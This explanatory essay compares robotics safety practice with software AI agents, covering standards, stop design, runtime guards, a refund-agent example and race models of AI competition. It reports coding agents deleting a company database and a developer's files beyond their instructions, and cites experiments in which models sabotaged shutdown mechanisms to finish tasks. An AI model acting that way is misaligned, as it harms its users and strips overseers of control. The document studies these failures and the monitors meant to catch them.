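If the allegations are true, Figure AI did something worse than leave safety until later, because investors saw a safety plan that the company then abandoned. The case is an ordinary employment dispute if Figure AI is right. Either way, a written safety plan is poor evidence that a company is following the prescribed order, since outsiders rarely see what happens to the plan afterwards.

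### Rules that arrive after the machines

Balancing robots were also in use before they had their own standard, according to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the British trade body MTA published. The proposal explains that the existing standards for industrial robots, driverless trucks and service robots each leave out part of the problem. ISO 10218, for example, doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around.

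ISO approved the project in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and hope to publish the standard around May 2028. ISO's project page lists it as a committee draft under consultation. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, 89 member countries still have to vote on the draft.

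If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will reach its first customers about a year before the standard for robots like it is ready. Agility is helping to write that standard, which brings in people who know how a safety controller can make a robot fall over but also gives a manufacturer some influence over the rules for its own product. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't set requirements for humanoids in shops or homes. A second part, on fitting these robots into particular workplaces, is still to come.

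ISO 12100 already applies to machinery of every kind, so builders don't have to wait until 2028 to follow the general order. Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at the US trade group A3, advises humanoid companies to plan their safety architecture and certification from the start of development. She says a standard isn't law, but companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification.

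European law will change sooner, in January 2027, when the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. The regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour, though people may disagree about whether that includes a model that stops learning before the robot ships.

Under the regulation, somebody who modifies a machine after its sale can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This happens if the manufacturer didn't plan for the change and it creates a new hazard that calls for significant new protection. A factory that removes the fence around an older robot and relies on new detection software could be in this position. It would then have to repeat the risk assessment, starting with the description of the task, for a robot that may have been working there for years.

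## Whether the robotics order suits software agents

Robots and software agents both work in a loop of observing, acting and observing the result. In the talk *Agents are Robots Too*, Hu (2025), an engineer who used to work on self-driving cars, points out that the world doesn't reset when a task ends. A car still takes up space on the road, and a file that an agent deleted stays deleted.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that builders of language-model systems are roughly where robotics was decades ago, when the methods for reasoning about robots' behaviour were no longer adequate. If so, agent builders could avoid the accidents and adopt the order that robot builders eventually settled on, which is to assess the hazards, design the protection, and only then run the machine near people.

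This argument needs more than a shared loop. The order suits a fenced robot arm because of six conditions, which hold unevenly elsewhere.

| Condition | Fenced arm | Humanoid | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is hard to undo | Yes, for injuries | Yes, for injuries | For leaked data and some payments |
| Builders can list the hazards in advance | Mostly | Mainly the physical ones | Mostly, because it has few tools |
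| A safe stopped state exists | Usually | Only after a controlled stop | Only between certain steps |
| Safety can be separate from capability | Yes | Partly | For limits on money and access |
| Repairs after sale are expensive | Yes | For hardware | Not for code |
| Someone can refuse an unsafe product | Yes | Increasingly | Hardly anyone outside the shop |

### Harm that is hard to undo

A robot arm that crushes a hand does permanent damage, while a software agent's mistakes range from trivial to permanent, sometimes within one task. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes by how fully someone could undo a successful call. They put 333 in the least severe class, which covers calls that only read data, and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. Sufi later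 reviewed 148 tools, relying heavily on AI suggestions, and kept the draft rating for 75 but rated 67 as harder to undo.

Whether a deleted database can be recovered depends on the precautions taken beforehand. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and its backups in a single call. The hosting company, Railway, at first seemed unable to recover anything, but it later restored the data, apparently in full, and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. PocketOS still had a 30-hour outage.

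TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was cleaning up a test folder when it followed shortcuts back to a developer's real files. It deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes, along with the stored contents of the project's version history. The developer apparently had no copy elsewhere.

A backup that the agent can't delete is itself an early control. This weakens the argument, which people sometimes make, that agents can do without early controls because software is easy to undo. Controls for undoing an agent's actions also seem uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some way to roll back a bad decision in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

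Restoring a backup can also undo too much. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's mistake. A backup also can't reverse the disclosure of private information, such as a customer's address that a stranger has already read.

For the refund agent, this condition holds strongly for customer data and hardly at all for notes in the case file. It holds partly for payments, because the shop may not get the money back.

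Developers might also loosen the checks that prevent mistakes if recovering from one takes almost no effort. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) propose this hypothesis in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* but haven't measured the effect.

### Hazards a builder can list in advance

A fenced robot arm does one job in one place. Alexander Robey, quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), says builders of older robots could anticipate most risks, so having the robots shut down at preset limits was often enough.

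That is no longer true of robots meant to do any household task. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to list every constraint such a robot would need, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or not leaving a blanket on a space heater. A humanoid that only carries crates in a warehouse needs fewer constraints, but its builder still has to consider everyone who might walk past.

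The refund agent is more like the arm than the household robot. Its two payment tools can cause only a few kinds of harm, even if it is hard to foresee how each could happen. The developer who lost 48,218 files had seen the danger and told the agent to leave the working files alone, but evidently hadn't expected it to reach them through shortcuts in a test folder.

Robot engineers get around this problem by defining states that the system must never enter, whatever sequence of actions leads there. They call the remaining states the safe set. For the shop, the safe set could be every state in which refunds and store credit together come to no more than the price of the order. This rule catches the double payments that stayed under the shop's $500 cap, because it limits the running total instead of each payment. There is no such short rule for a general assistant with access to somebody's whole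 computer, so its builders face something more like the blueberry problem.

### Stopping between the cancellation and the refund

Suppose the refund agent cancels an order for a lamp, and an employee presses the stop button before the agent refunds the customer. The agent stops, but the customer has neither the lamp nor the money.

A robot arm behind a safety fence can usually stop at any moment without making things worse, provided it doesn't drop what it is holding. A humanoid may fall over if it loses power, and freezing isn't always safe either. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would leave the robot standing near the child, still holding the pan.

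Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controls, so operators follow a shutdown sequence. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely define a safe state.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests how agents respond to an interruption and gives a sensible general definition of how they should respond. The agent stops changing things, holds queued operations, saves its place, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit permission to resume. This works well for an agent halfway through renaming files, but in the lamp case the customer has to wait until somebody reads the report.

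Bhatia and Neuman describe a worse case. A user's agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to offer the user that choice before ending the process, though they admit that the user may be asleep.

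Database engineers have a partial remedy called a saga, which pairs each step with a compensating action and runs those actions in reverse order if a later step fails. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to agents. The shop could compensate for a cancelled order by reinstating it, if nobody else has bought the last lamp. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) explains that this is weaker than undoing a change inside one database, because other systems can see and act on the cancellation before it is reversed, and compensation restores only an equivalent state, with no guarantee that it is correct.

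*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation can also fail. An error message from the payment company doesn't prove that the payment failed, so an agent that tries again may pay twice.

It is better to give the agent an equivalent of a humanoid's controlled stop, so that it doesn't stop halfway. *Atomix* (2026) groups related tool calls and makes their effects permanent only when the whole group is ready. The shop could treat the cancellation and the refund as one unit, so that a stop takes effect before both or after both, and send the confirmation email last, because nobody can recall it. If the payment company doesn't respond within a minute, the case goes to an employee.

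So the refund agent can have a safe stopped state, but only if somebody designs it, which is easier before the payment tools are in use. Outside companies complicate the design because, as Perez observes, the developer, the business using an agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system. A payment the shop has already handed to another company may go through after the agent has stopped.

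### Acting before failure becomes unavoidable

Ramnauth and colleagues want to apply three robotics practices to software agents. The first is a runtime limit that predicts the result of a proposed action and blocks or changes the action before the system reaches an unsafe state. The second is a simpler fallback that takes over when the main controller is outside the conditions in which its builders trust it. The third is to keep the mechanism that enforces both separate from the model that performs the task.

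They built a version for conversation, in which an observer model checks what another model is about to say and can tell it to try again or change direction. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They concede that it offers no absolute guarantees, because a program can't reliably measure a person's state or fully define a social norm.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested the idea where failure is easier to measure. Their guardrail, ReGuard, starts from a safety margin, ℓ. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. From the agent's current situation z, ReGuard estimates:

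V(z) = the maximum, over all strategies, of the minimum future value of ℓ

V is the smallest safety margin the system will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, no strategy can prevent failure. ReGuard applies the same test to each action the agent proposes. If the agent could still avoid failure after taking the action, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own action. A small language model with about one billion parameters both evaluates the proposed actions and chooses the substitutes. It learned to do this by trial and error in a simulator.

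One of the shopping tests shows why looking ahead matters. The cart held seven items costing $469.89 in total, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove only five items before checkout. An unguarded agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal made the cart cheaper, so checking each step alone would have revealed no problem. But after the third removal, the agent could no longer meet the budget, because it had only two removals left and the two cheapest items still in the cart cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together. It checked out at $118.98, while ReGuard got the same cart down to $40.94.

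ReGuard and GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model with no special training for the task, each met the budget for seven of eight carts. Three small Llama models met it for four or five. With only eight carts, these differences are weak evidence, and current models might not need ReGuard's help.

The driving results are stronger. When ReGuard steered a simulated car using only text descriptions of the road, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that knew the car's exact position succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, succeeded in 39.5%.

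Pandya and colleagues also let other models drive, with a guard stepping in when it predicted danger. A guard that could only stop had the lowest failure rate, because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. But no more cars reached their goal with this guard than with none. A real drive can't be ended this way, so a test that counts only failures would favour the wrong guard.

ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions from which its fallback would fail. It also needs a realistic simulator and a fixed definition of failure. The shop could partly simulate its work by replaying old cases with a fake payment tool, though recorded customers can't react to anything new. The shop has one advantage over a car, because its fallback can be an employee who reviews the case later.

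A system can also use reversibility to limit what an agent does at runtime. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that rejects tool calls below a threshold of reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that asks for approval before an agent sends anything out after reading data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Their guard would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have paused 18. The guard would have paused the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Both rules would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, which is a lot if an employee has to answer.

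### Safety inside the model or outside it

A small, separate controller can cut a robot arm's power because doing so requires no understanding of the arm's job. Researchers disagree about how separate safety controls can remain once a machine needs judgement.

Some would build safety into the model itself. A robot told to clean the kitchen has to know not to mix bleach and ammonia, and nobody could write a rule for every such hazard. Training can cover situations that no rule mentions, and even an instruction helps. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that agents became substantially safer when their instructions told them they could quit.

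But an agent may not follow an instruction to stop. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. Those situations were artificial, and Perez also cites a test with ordinary scenarios in which models resisted about 16% of the time. The shop can revoke the agent's payment credentials whatever the model writes, so it doesn't need to know which figure applies to its agent. In this respect, the refund agent is easier to separate from its safety functions than a balancing humanoid.

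Kim and colleagues argue for separate modules that no action can bypass. In their design, one gate checks whether a plan makes sense and another limits the robot's movements. In the hot pan example, the two would share information, and the robot would keep 1 metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3, slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away.

They acknowledge that a gate that recognises a dangerous plan probably needs a large model too, and that this model may have learned from much the same text as the one it checks. Suppose the refund agent proposes a wrong payment in 1% of cases and a guard model misses 10% of wrong payments in tests. If their mistakes are unrelated, one case in 1,000 ends in a wrong payment. But if the guard misses half of the agent's wrong payments, the figure rises to one in 200. A rule in ordinary code doesn't share the model's blind spots.

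Sinha and colleagues object to adding safety to a finished robot and want it to shape the training data, model, hardware and tests from the beginning. Their best examples are physical. A robot that can't smell, for instance, won't detect spoiled milk, however good its software is. They add that a guard for a general-purpose robot may need to recognize as many situations as the robot does, which would make it hard to build as a small addition. They argue for their position, though, without comparing robots designed for safety from the beginning with robots that had it added later.

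The robotics order worked for machines with narrow jobs, which weakens the case for applying it wholesale to software agents. General-purpose robots now share the open-ended hazards of software agents, but roboticists haven't yet worked out how to control these hazards, so agent builders can't copy a solution from them.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Robey and his co-authors recommend combining explicit rules, checkpoints at several stages and safety training. For the refund agent, the sensible division is for the model to assess the complaint and a guard model to check doubtful assessments, with neither able to control the amount or destination of the refund.

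### A fix that reaches everyone in an hour

Factories had 24 months to fix dangerous robot workcells after the 1999 standard. A software company can sometimes update every customer in an hour, which seems like a good reason to release an agent first and fix its safety problems later.

Suppose a company supplies refund agents to 5,000 shops, each handling ten refunds an hour, and a fault sends 1% of refunds, or 500 an hour, to the wrong card. If the company takes two days to notice the fault and an hour to update every agent, 24,000 refunds go wrong before it notices and another 500 during the update. Finding the fault on the first morning would prevent far more wrong refunds than a faster update, which could prevent at most 500. But the company can only find it that early if it built the necessary logs before the fault occurred.

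A fix also has to be developed before it can be sent out. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored them worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier to block a known way around their safeguards. The company withdrew the models quickly but took 19 days to restore them, although talks with the government may explain part of that time.

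Fast updates can also spread mistakes quickly. A bad update can reach all 5,000 shops within a morning, whereas a badly fitted brake affects only one robot. A humanoid robot falls in between because its maker can send it new software overnight but can't add a sensor that way.

Low repair costs strengthen the case for delaying the tone filter, but they don't help the 24,000 people whose money has already gone elsewhere.

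### Who can refuse an unsafe agent

A factory can refuse to buy a robot arm without a proper stop circuit, and a safety inspector can object to one already installed. Customers increasingly ask humanoid makers for certification. These pressures give builders a commercial reason to do safety work early, because those who skip it may be unable to sell their robots.

The shop builds its refund agent for its own use, so it has no buyer to satisfy. Customers bear much of the risk but never see the agent's permissions. The payment company is the nearest thing to an inspector, because it could probably insist on narrower access before issuing credentials.

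The law adds little so far. Perez examined 40 sets of rules and guidelines for AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could start again. The June order shows that a government can block a model after release, but it was an export-control measure. Anthropic couldn't have designed its product in advance to meet that order, whereas a robot builder can design to a published standard.

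Legal authority wouldn't be enough by itself. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. When a stop was possible in principle, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for it.

### What the shop can borrow

Robot builders prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and this preference applies almost unchanged to software agents because it doesn't depend on weight or speed. The same is true of their habit of asking who could be hurt before choosing a control. The shop can also use a designed stop, if it plans for refunds that the stop interrupts, and a separate safety layer, if it uses that layer for limits that ordinary code can check.

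Software agents can get their safety controls later than robots. A robot arm can injure someone on its first test, so its builder needs a fence by then. The shop can test its agent with a fake payment tool and invented customers, so mistakes don't affect real money or people. It needs the controls in place by the agent's first live payment or first real customer record, whichever comes first.

Robotics' reliability grades don't transfer well to software agents because they rely on known failure rates for parts. A guard model fails on particular inputs, and a fraudster who finds one can reuse it every day, so a low failure rate in ordinary tests is weak evidence of how the model will perform under attack. The shop therefore can't meaningfully certify its guard model to level d, although it can show that its payment tool has no destination field.

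The shop can't by itself create the institutions that would let an outsider block the agent's launch. It can imitate them by giving someone outside the development team that power, but they would still work for the company that wants the agent running.

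## Competition and the belief that safety controls slow deployment

If the shop builds narrow refund permissions before launch, everyone in the company can see the six-week delay, and somebody has to explain the $60,000 in lost savings. If the permissions later stop a wrong payment, nobody notices. A team that skips them launches on time and doesn't have to defend that choice until something goes wrong.

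The loss may also fall on other people. By the break-even rule, building the permissions early cost the shop $120,000, while waiting had an expected cost of $136,000, including an 80% chance of losing $50,000. Suppose the shop bears only $10,000 of that loss, and customers whose refunds went astray bear the other $40,000. Waiting then costs the shop an expected 0.8 × ($120,000 + $10,000), or $104,000, so it waits. This saves the shop an expected $16,000 compared with building early, but costs its customers an expected $32,000.

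This can happen without anyone at the shop being careless, because the shop has added up its own costs correctly. Building early would become the cheaper choice if the shop's share of the loss rose above $30,000. At $10,000 a week, it would also cost less than $104,000 if the delay fell below about four and a half weeks. Half of the $120,000 cost of building early comes from the delay, which the shop could avoid by building the permissions while it replays old cases. A team under pressure may never check whether the control has to delay the launch.

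### Markets that reward shipping first

Software companies have made this kind of calculation for decades. In his 2001 essay *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson blames insecure software at least as much on incentives as on missing technology. He describes three features of software markets. A product is often worth more to each user when many others use it. The first copy costs a great deal to make, and later copies cost almost nothing. Switching products is expensive for users.

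Together these features tend to leave one company with most of the market, so entering early is a large advantage. Anderson sums up the resulting approach as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets. A company that sells a platform also has to attract developers, and strict access controls make their work harder. At first, the company therefore does better with weak controls that leave users to deal with the problems.

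MCP's early lack of authorization rules looks like an example, but its origins as a local tool are a more innocent explanation.

The argument doesn't fit the refund shop very well. Nobody buys a lamp from the shop because other people use its refund agent, so launching six weeks earlier gains it six weeks of savings but no lasting hold on a market. A company that supplies refund agents to 5,000 shops is much closer to Anderson's case, because its customers would find it costly to switch. Managers at both companies might say they have to keep up with competitors, but only the supplier is likely to lose much by launching later.

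### A model of the race

Anderson's sellers skimp on security partly because other people bear the harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that competitors may skimp on safety even when they would be harmed too. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

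A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, so all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has now added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

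se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle on s = 0.5 and five teams on s = 0.2. The table uses the paper's formulas for three states of knowledge, with μ kept at 1.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
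| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone knows all of them | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, their knowledge of each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its level of safety depends on its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. A leader with a close rival has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

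Adding teams can instead lower the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The model assumes that safety slows a team down, because it subtracts s from c, so its results can't be evidence for that belief. They show only what follows if the belief is true. The model also assumes one prize, one winner and the same level of enmity between every pair of teams. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it doesn't let a team add precautions after winning.

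For the agents that most companies build, safety controls often barely slow deployment. A company won't lose a race because it spent an afternoon writing a spending cap. The race model is more relevant to work that takes months, such as testing a new frontier model.

### When restraint pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, suggest that companies might escape the same race. They doubt that coming first is always a large advantage, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what the rules will be. They also point out that drug companies profit from speed but don't race to the bottom on safety, and think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

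Their argument is easier to follow with numbers (invented here). Two companies sell refund agents, and each decides whether to build narrow permissions before launch. If both build them, each earns $6 million. If both skip them, incidents put customers off and each earns $3 million. If only one skips them, it earns $8 million and the careful company earns $1 million. Let p be the chance, in one company's view, that its rival will build them. Its expected earnings in millions are:

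Build: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p

Skip: 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p

A company earns $2 million more by skipping the permissions, whatever its rival does, yet both companies would be better off if they both built them. Economists call this a collective action problem.

Suppose some buyers now refuse an agent without the permissions when a rival offers one with them. A company that skips alone earns $5 million instead of $8 million, and building becomes the better choice once p is above two-thirds. Each company still has to trust the other to build, because if both skip, the buyers have no alternative and their preference has no effect. A company owes court damages whether or not its rival was careful, so if skipping brings expected damages of more than $2 million, building is more profitable at any value of p.

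Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a larger gain when every company is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a company that takes advantage of it, and a worse result when no company is careful. They acknowledge that real companies choose among many degrees of care and can't always tell what a rival is doing. Real races also last for many rounds, which usually helps because a company that cheats in one round has to deal with its rivals in the next.

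Agreements among companies have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues contrast the US chemical industry's safety programme with the nuclear industry's, which is generally considered more successful. They think the nuclear programme may have done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

### What managers say about speed

In a September 2026 report by the consultancy EY, 47% of US AI leaders said their organisation had bypassed its AI governance process for urgent deployments, according to IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down*. IT Brew gives no sample size, and the figure doesn't measure how often each organisation did this.

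Survey answers about speed and safety can depend as much on the wording of the question as on respondents' attitudes. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 85% of 500 US technology business leaders said their organisation put speed to market first and managed risks as the technology developed. The alternative was exhaustive vetting, which few people would choose. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey in which the research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 managers at large companies about their highest priorities. Strong governance, access controls and responsible use were named by 45%, and deploying AI as quickly as possible by only 26%.

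In the same survey, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted approval, monitoring and control to work better. These wishes are compatible if existing approvals are both slow and weak. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems. Help Net Security reports no figure for companies that deployed slowly, so it is unclear whether fast deployment made these problems more common.

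Some evidence supports the belief that controls cause delay. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* describes an IBM survey in which 77% of 100 British AI leaders said that risk, governance and compliance processes slowed them down. "Governance" here includes committees and paperwork, though, as well as controls on a running agent. In ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*, Warren Olivier, an executive at the data company Cloudera, says that somebody has to approve the data sources, the access to results and the plan for errors in each new project. Staff often do this by hand, and may repeat it for every data centre a project uses.

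This kind of delay comes from repeating the same review. We can infer little from it about a permission limit that a company builds once and reuses.

Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) describes a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which agents were the AI projects that these reviews most often slowed, paused or complicated. The reviews may be clumsy, or reviewers may be rightly spending their time on the riskiest projects.

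Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, and 21% rated their own organisation's governance model for agents as mature. Deloitte also warns that adding oversight later is probably slower and costlier, but cites only an earlier article of its own. Deloitte, EY and IBM all sell advice on AI and benefit when executives worry about their controls. That may influence which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, even if the figures are accurate.

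None of these surveys recorded when a company added its controls. An executive may also not know what permissions an agent has, or may not want to admit that nobody knows.

### Whether controls speed up adoption

Sellers of governance tools often make the opposite claim, that good controls help companies deploy more agents and deploy them sooner. Controls could do this by reducing rollbacks, since a team that has to withdraw an agent loses the time it saved by launching early. The best-known figures are evidence against this. They come from a January 2026 survey of 2,527 executives by Sinch, which sells communication services to businesses. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* reports that 74% of companies had rolled back or cancelled a customer communication agent because of a governance failure, compared with 81% of those that called their guardrails fully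 mature.

Sinch suspects that companies with better monitoring find more faults. They may also run more agents, or have built their guardrails because of a rollback. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it can't show whether the rollbacks prevented harm or followed it.

A rollback is still expensive, whatever it shows about a company's controls. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), a marketing brochure, describes engineers having to diagnose and rebuild the agent. Among its North American respondents, 38% named brand damage as the biggest effect of an agent's failure, and 32% named a longer customer support queue.

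In Cloudera's survey, 98% of organisations had withdrawn an AI deployment because of errors or unexpected behaviour. Olivier rightly points out that a company can only withdraw a system it is watching, but when nearly every organisation has done so, the answer can't be used to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. If they could start again, 49% of respondents said they would strengthen governance from the outset, while 46% would have invested earlier in data quality, 45% in infrastructure and 45% in training. Respondents seem to wish they had done most things sooner, so the 49% figure is weak support for early controls in particular.

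Other surveys do link controls with wider use of agents. According to IT-Online's *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (2026), an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives found that organisations with control built into their AI systems deployed 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and had 25% fewer incidents. If both figures are averages per organisation, those with built-in control had about 95% fewer incidents per agent. Controls alone could hardly explain that difference, so the organisations probably also differ in size and skill, and perhaps in what they count as an agent.

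EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports responses from 1,754 business and government leaders. Only 6% (about 105) said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. In this group, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others, and 64% listed time or cost savings among the most valuable results, compared with 39%. EY states that this is correlation, not causation. EY (2025) found a similar pattern among 975 executives, where companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth.

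A causal link is at least plausible. A shop that can spot a wrong refund within a minute and reverse it has less need to make each customer wait for an employee's approval. But successful companies can also afford more controls, and a company may trust an agent without good reason.

Products that changed over time are better evidence than these surveys. Claude Code's sandbox made the agent quicker to use, and Agility needs better safety functions to sell to customers who want robots in aisles where people work. Software agents that won customers because of their controls are harder to find, perhaps because few software buyers can refuse a product as firmly as a factory can refuse a robot.

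### Developers and the call to slow down

AI developers have made promises that depend on what their rivals do. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly general AI before OpenAI did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change publicly.

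A clause like this reduces what a company loses by being careful alone, which might make it more willing to promise safeguards. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful of them can lower the standard for all.

Employees spoke more openly about this problem after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development, in case that became necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the industry may have to pace development so that society has time to adapt.

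On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but it cannot take the other two alone. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains that US companies might need waivers from antitrust law before they could coordinate.

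Critics replied that Anthropic would profit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, argues in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that a leading developer earns more by selling the models it already has, because training a new one costs billions of dollars and most business customers don't use the newest ones. New rules could also hurt cheaper rivals, such as Chinese developers and those that publish their models for anyone to use.

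In the same article, Minyang Jiang of the lending company Credibly objects that a company that slows down loses ground to competitors that don't. Mikhailov, the other critic, thinks slowing down is profitable. Both can be right, because Jiang's point applies to a company that slows down alone and Mikhailov's to companies that slow down together. Amodei's claim that pacing wouldn't sacrifice commercial advantage is also about a coordinated slowdown.

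The profit motive is a good reason to look closely at Amodei's plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would stifle new companies and protect established ones. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors usually means less danger, so such rules could make AI safer and Anthropic richer. Customers would pay for that safety through higher prices, which would be worth paying only if the rules slowed the risky work.

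In 2001, Anderson described a problem with having companies pay for their own evaluations. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying secure products, the seller paid the evaluator, so it had reason to look for the one that would ask the fewest questions. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator working inside the company can see far more than one that receives a finished product, but it still has a financial incentive to keep a large client.

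Checking an agreed speed limit would be harder still. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with checking arms treaties, which limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. The article also applies a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. By the article's account, this situation ends in the model because the laggard grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not because it runs short of chips, yet Amodei gives more space to restricting China's chips than to sharing information about incidents.

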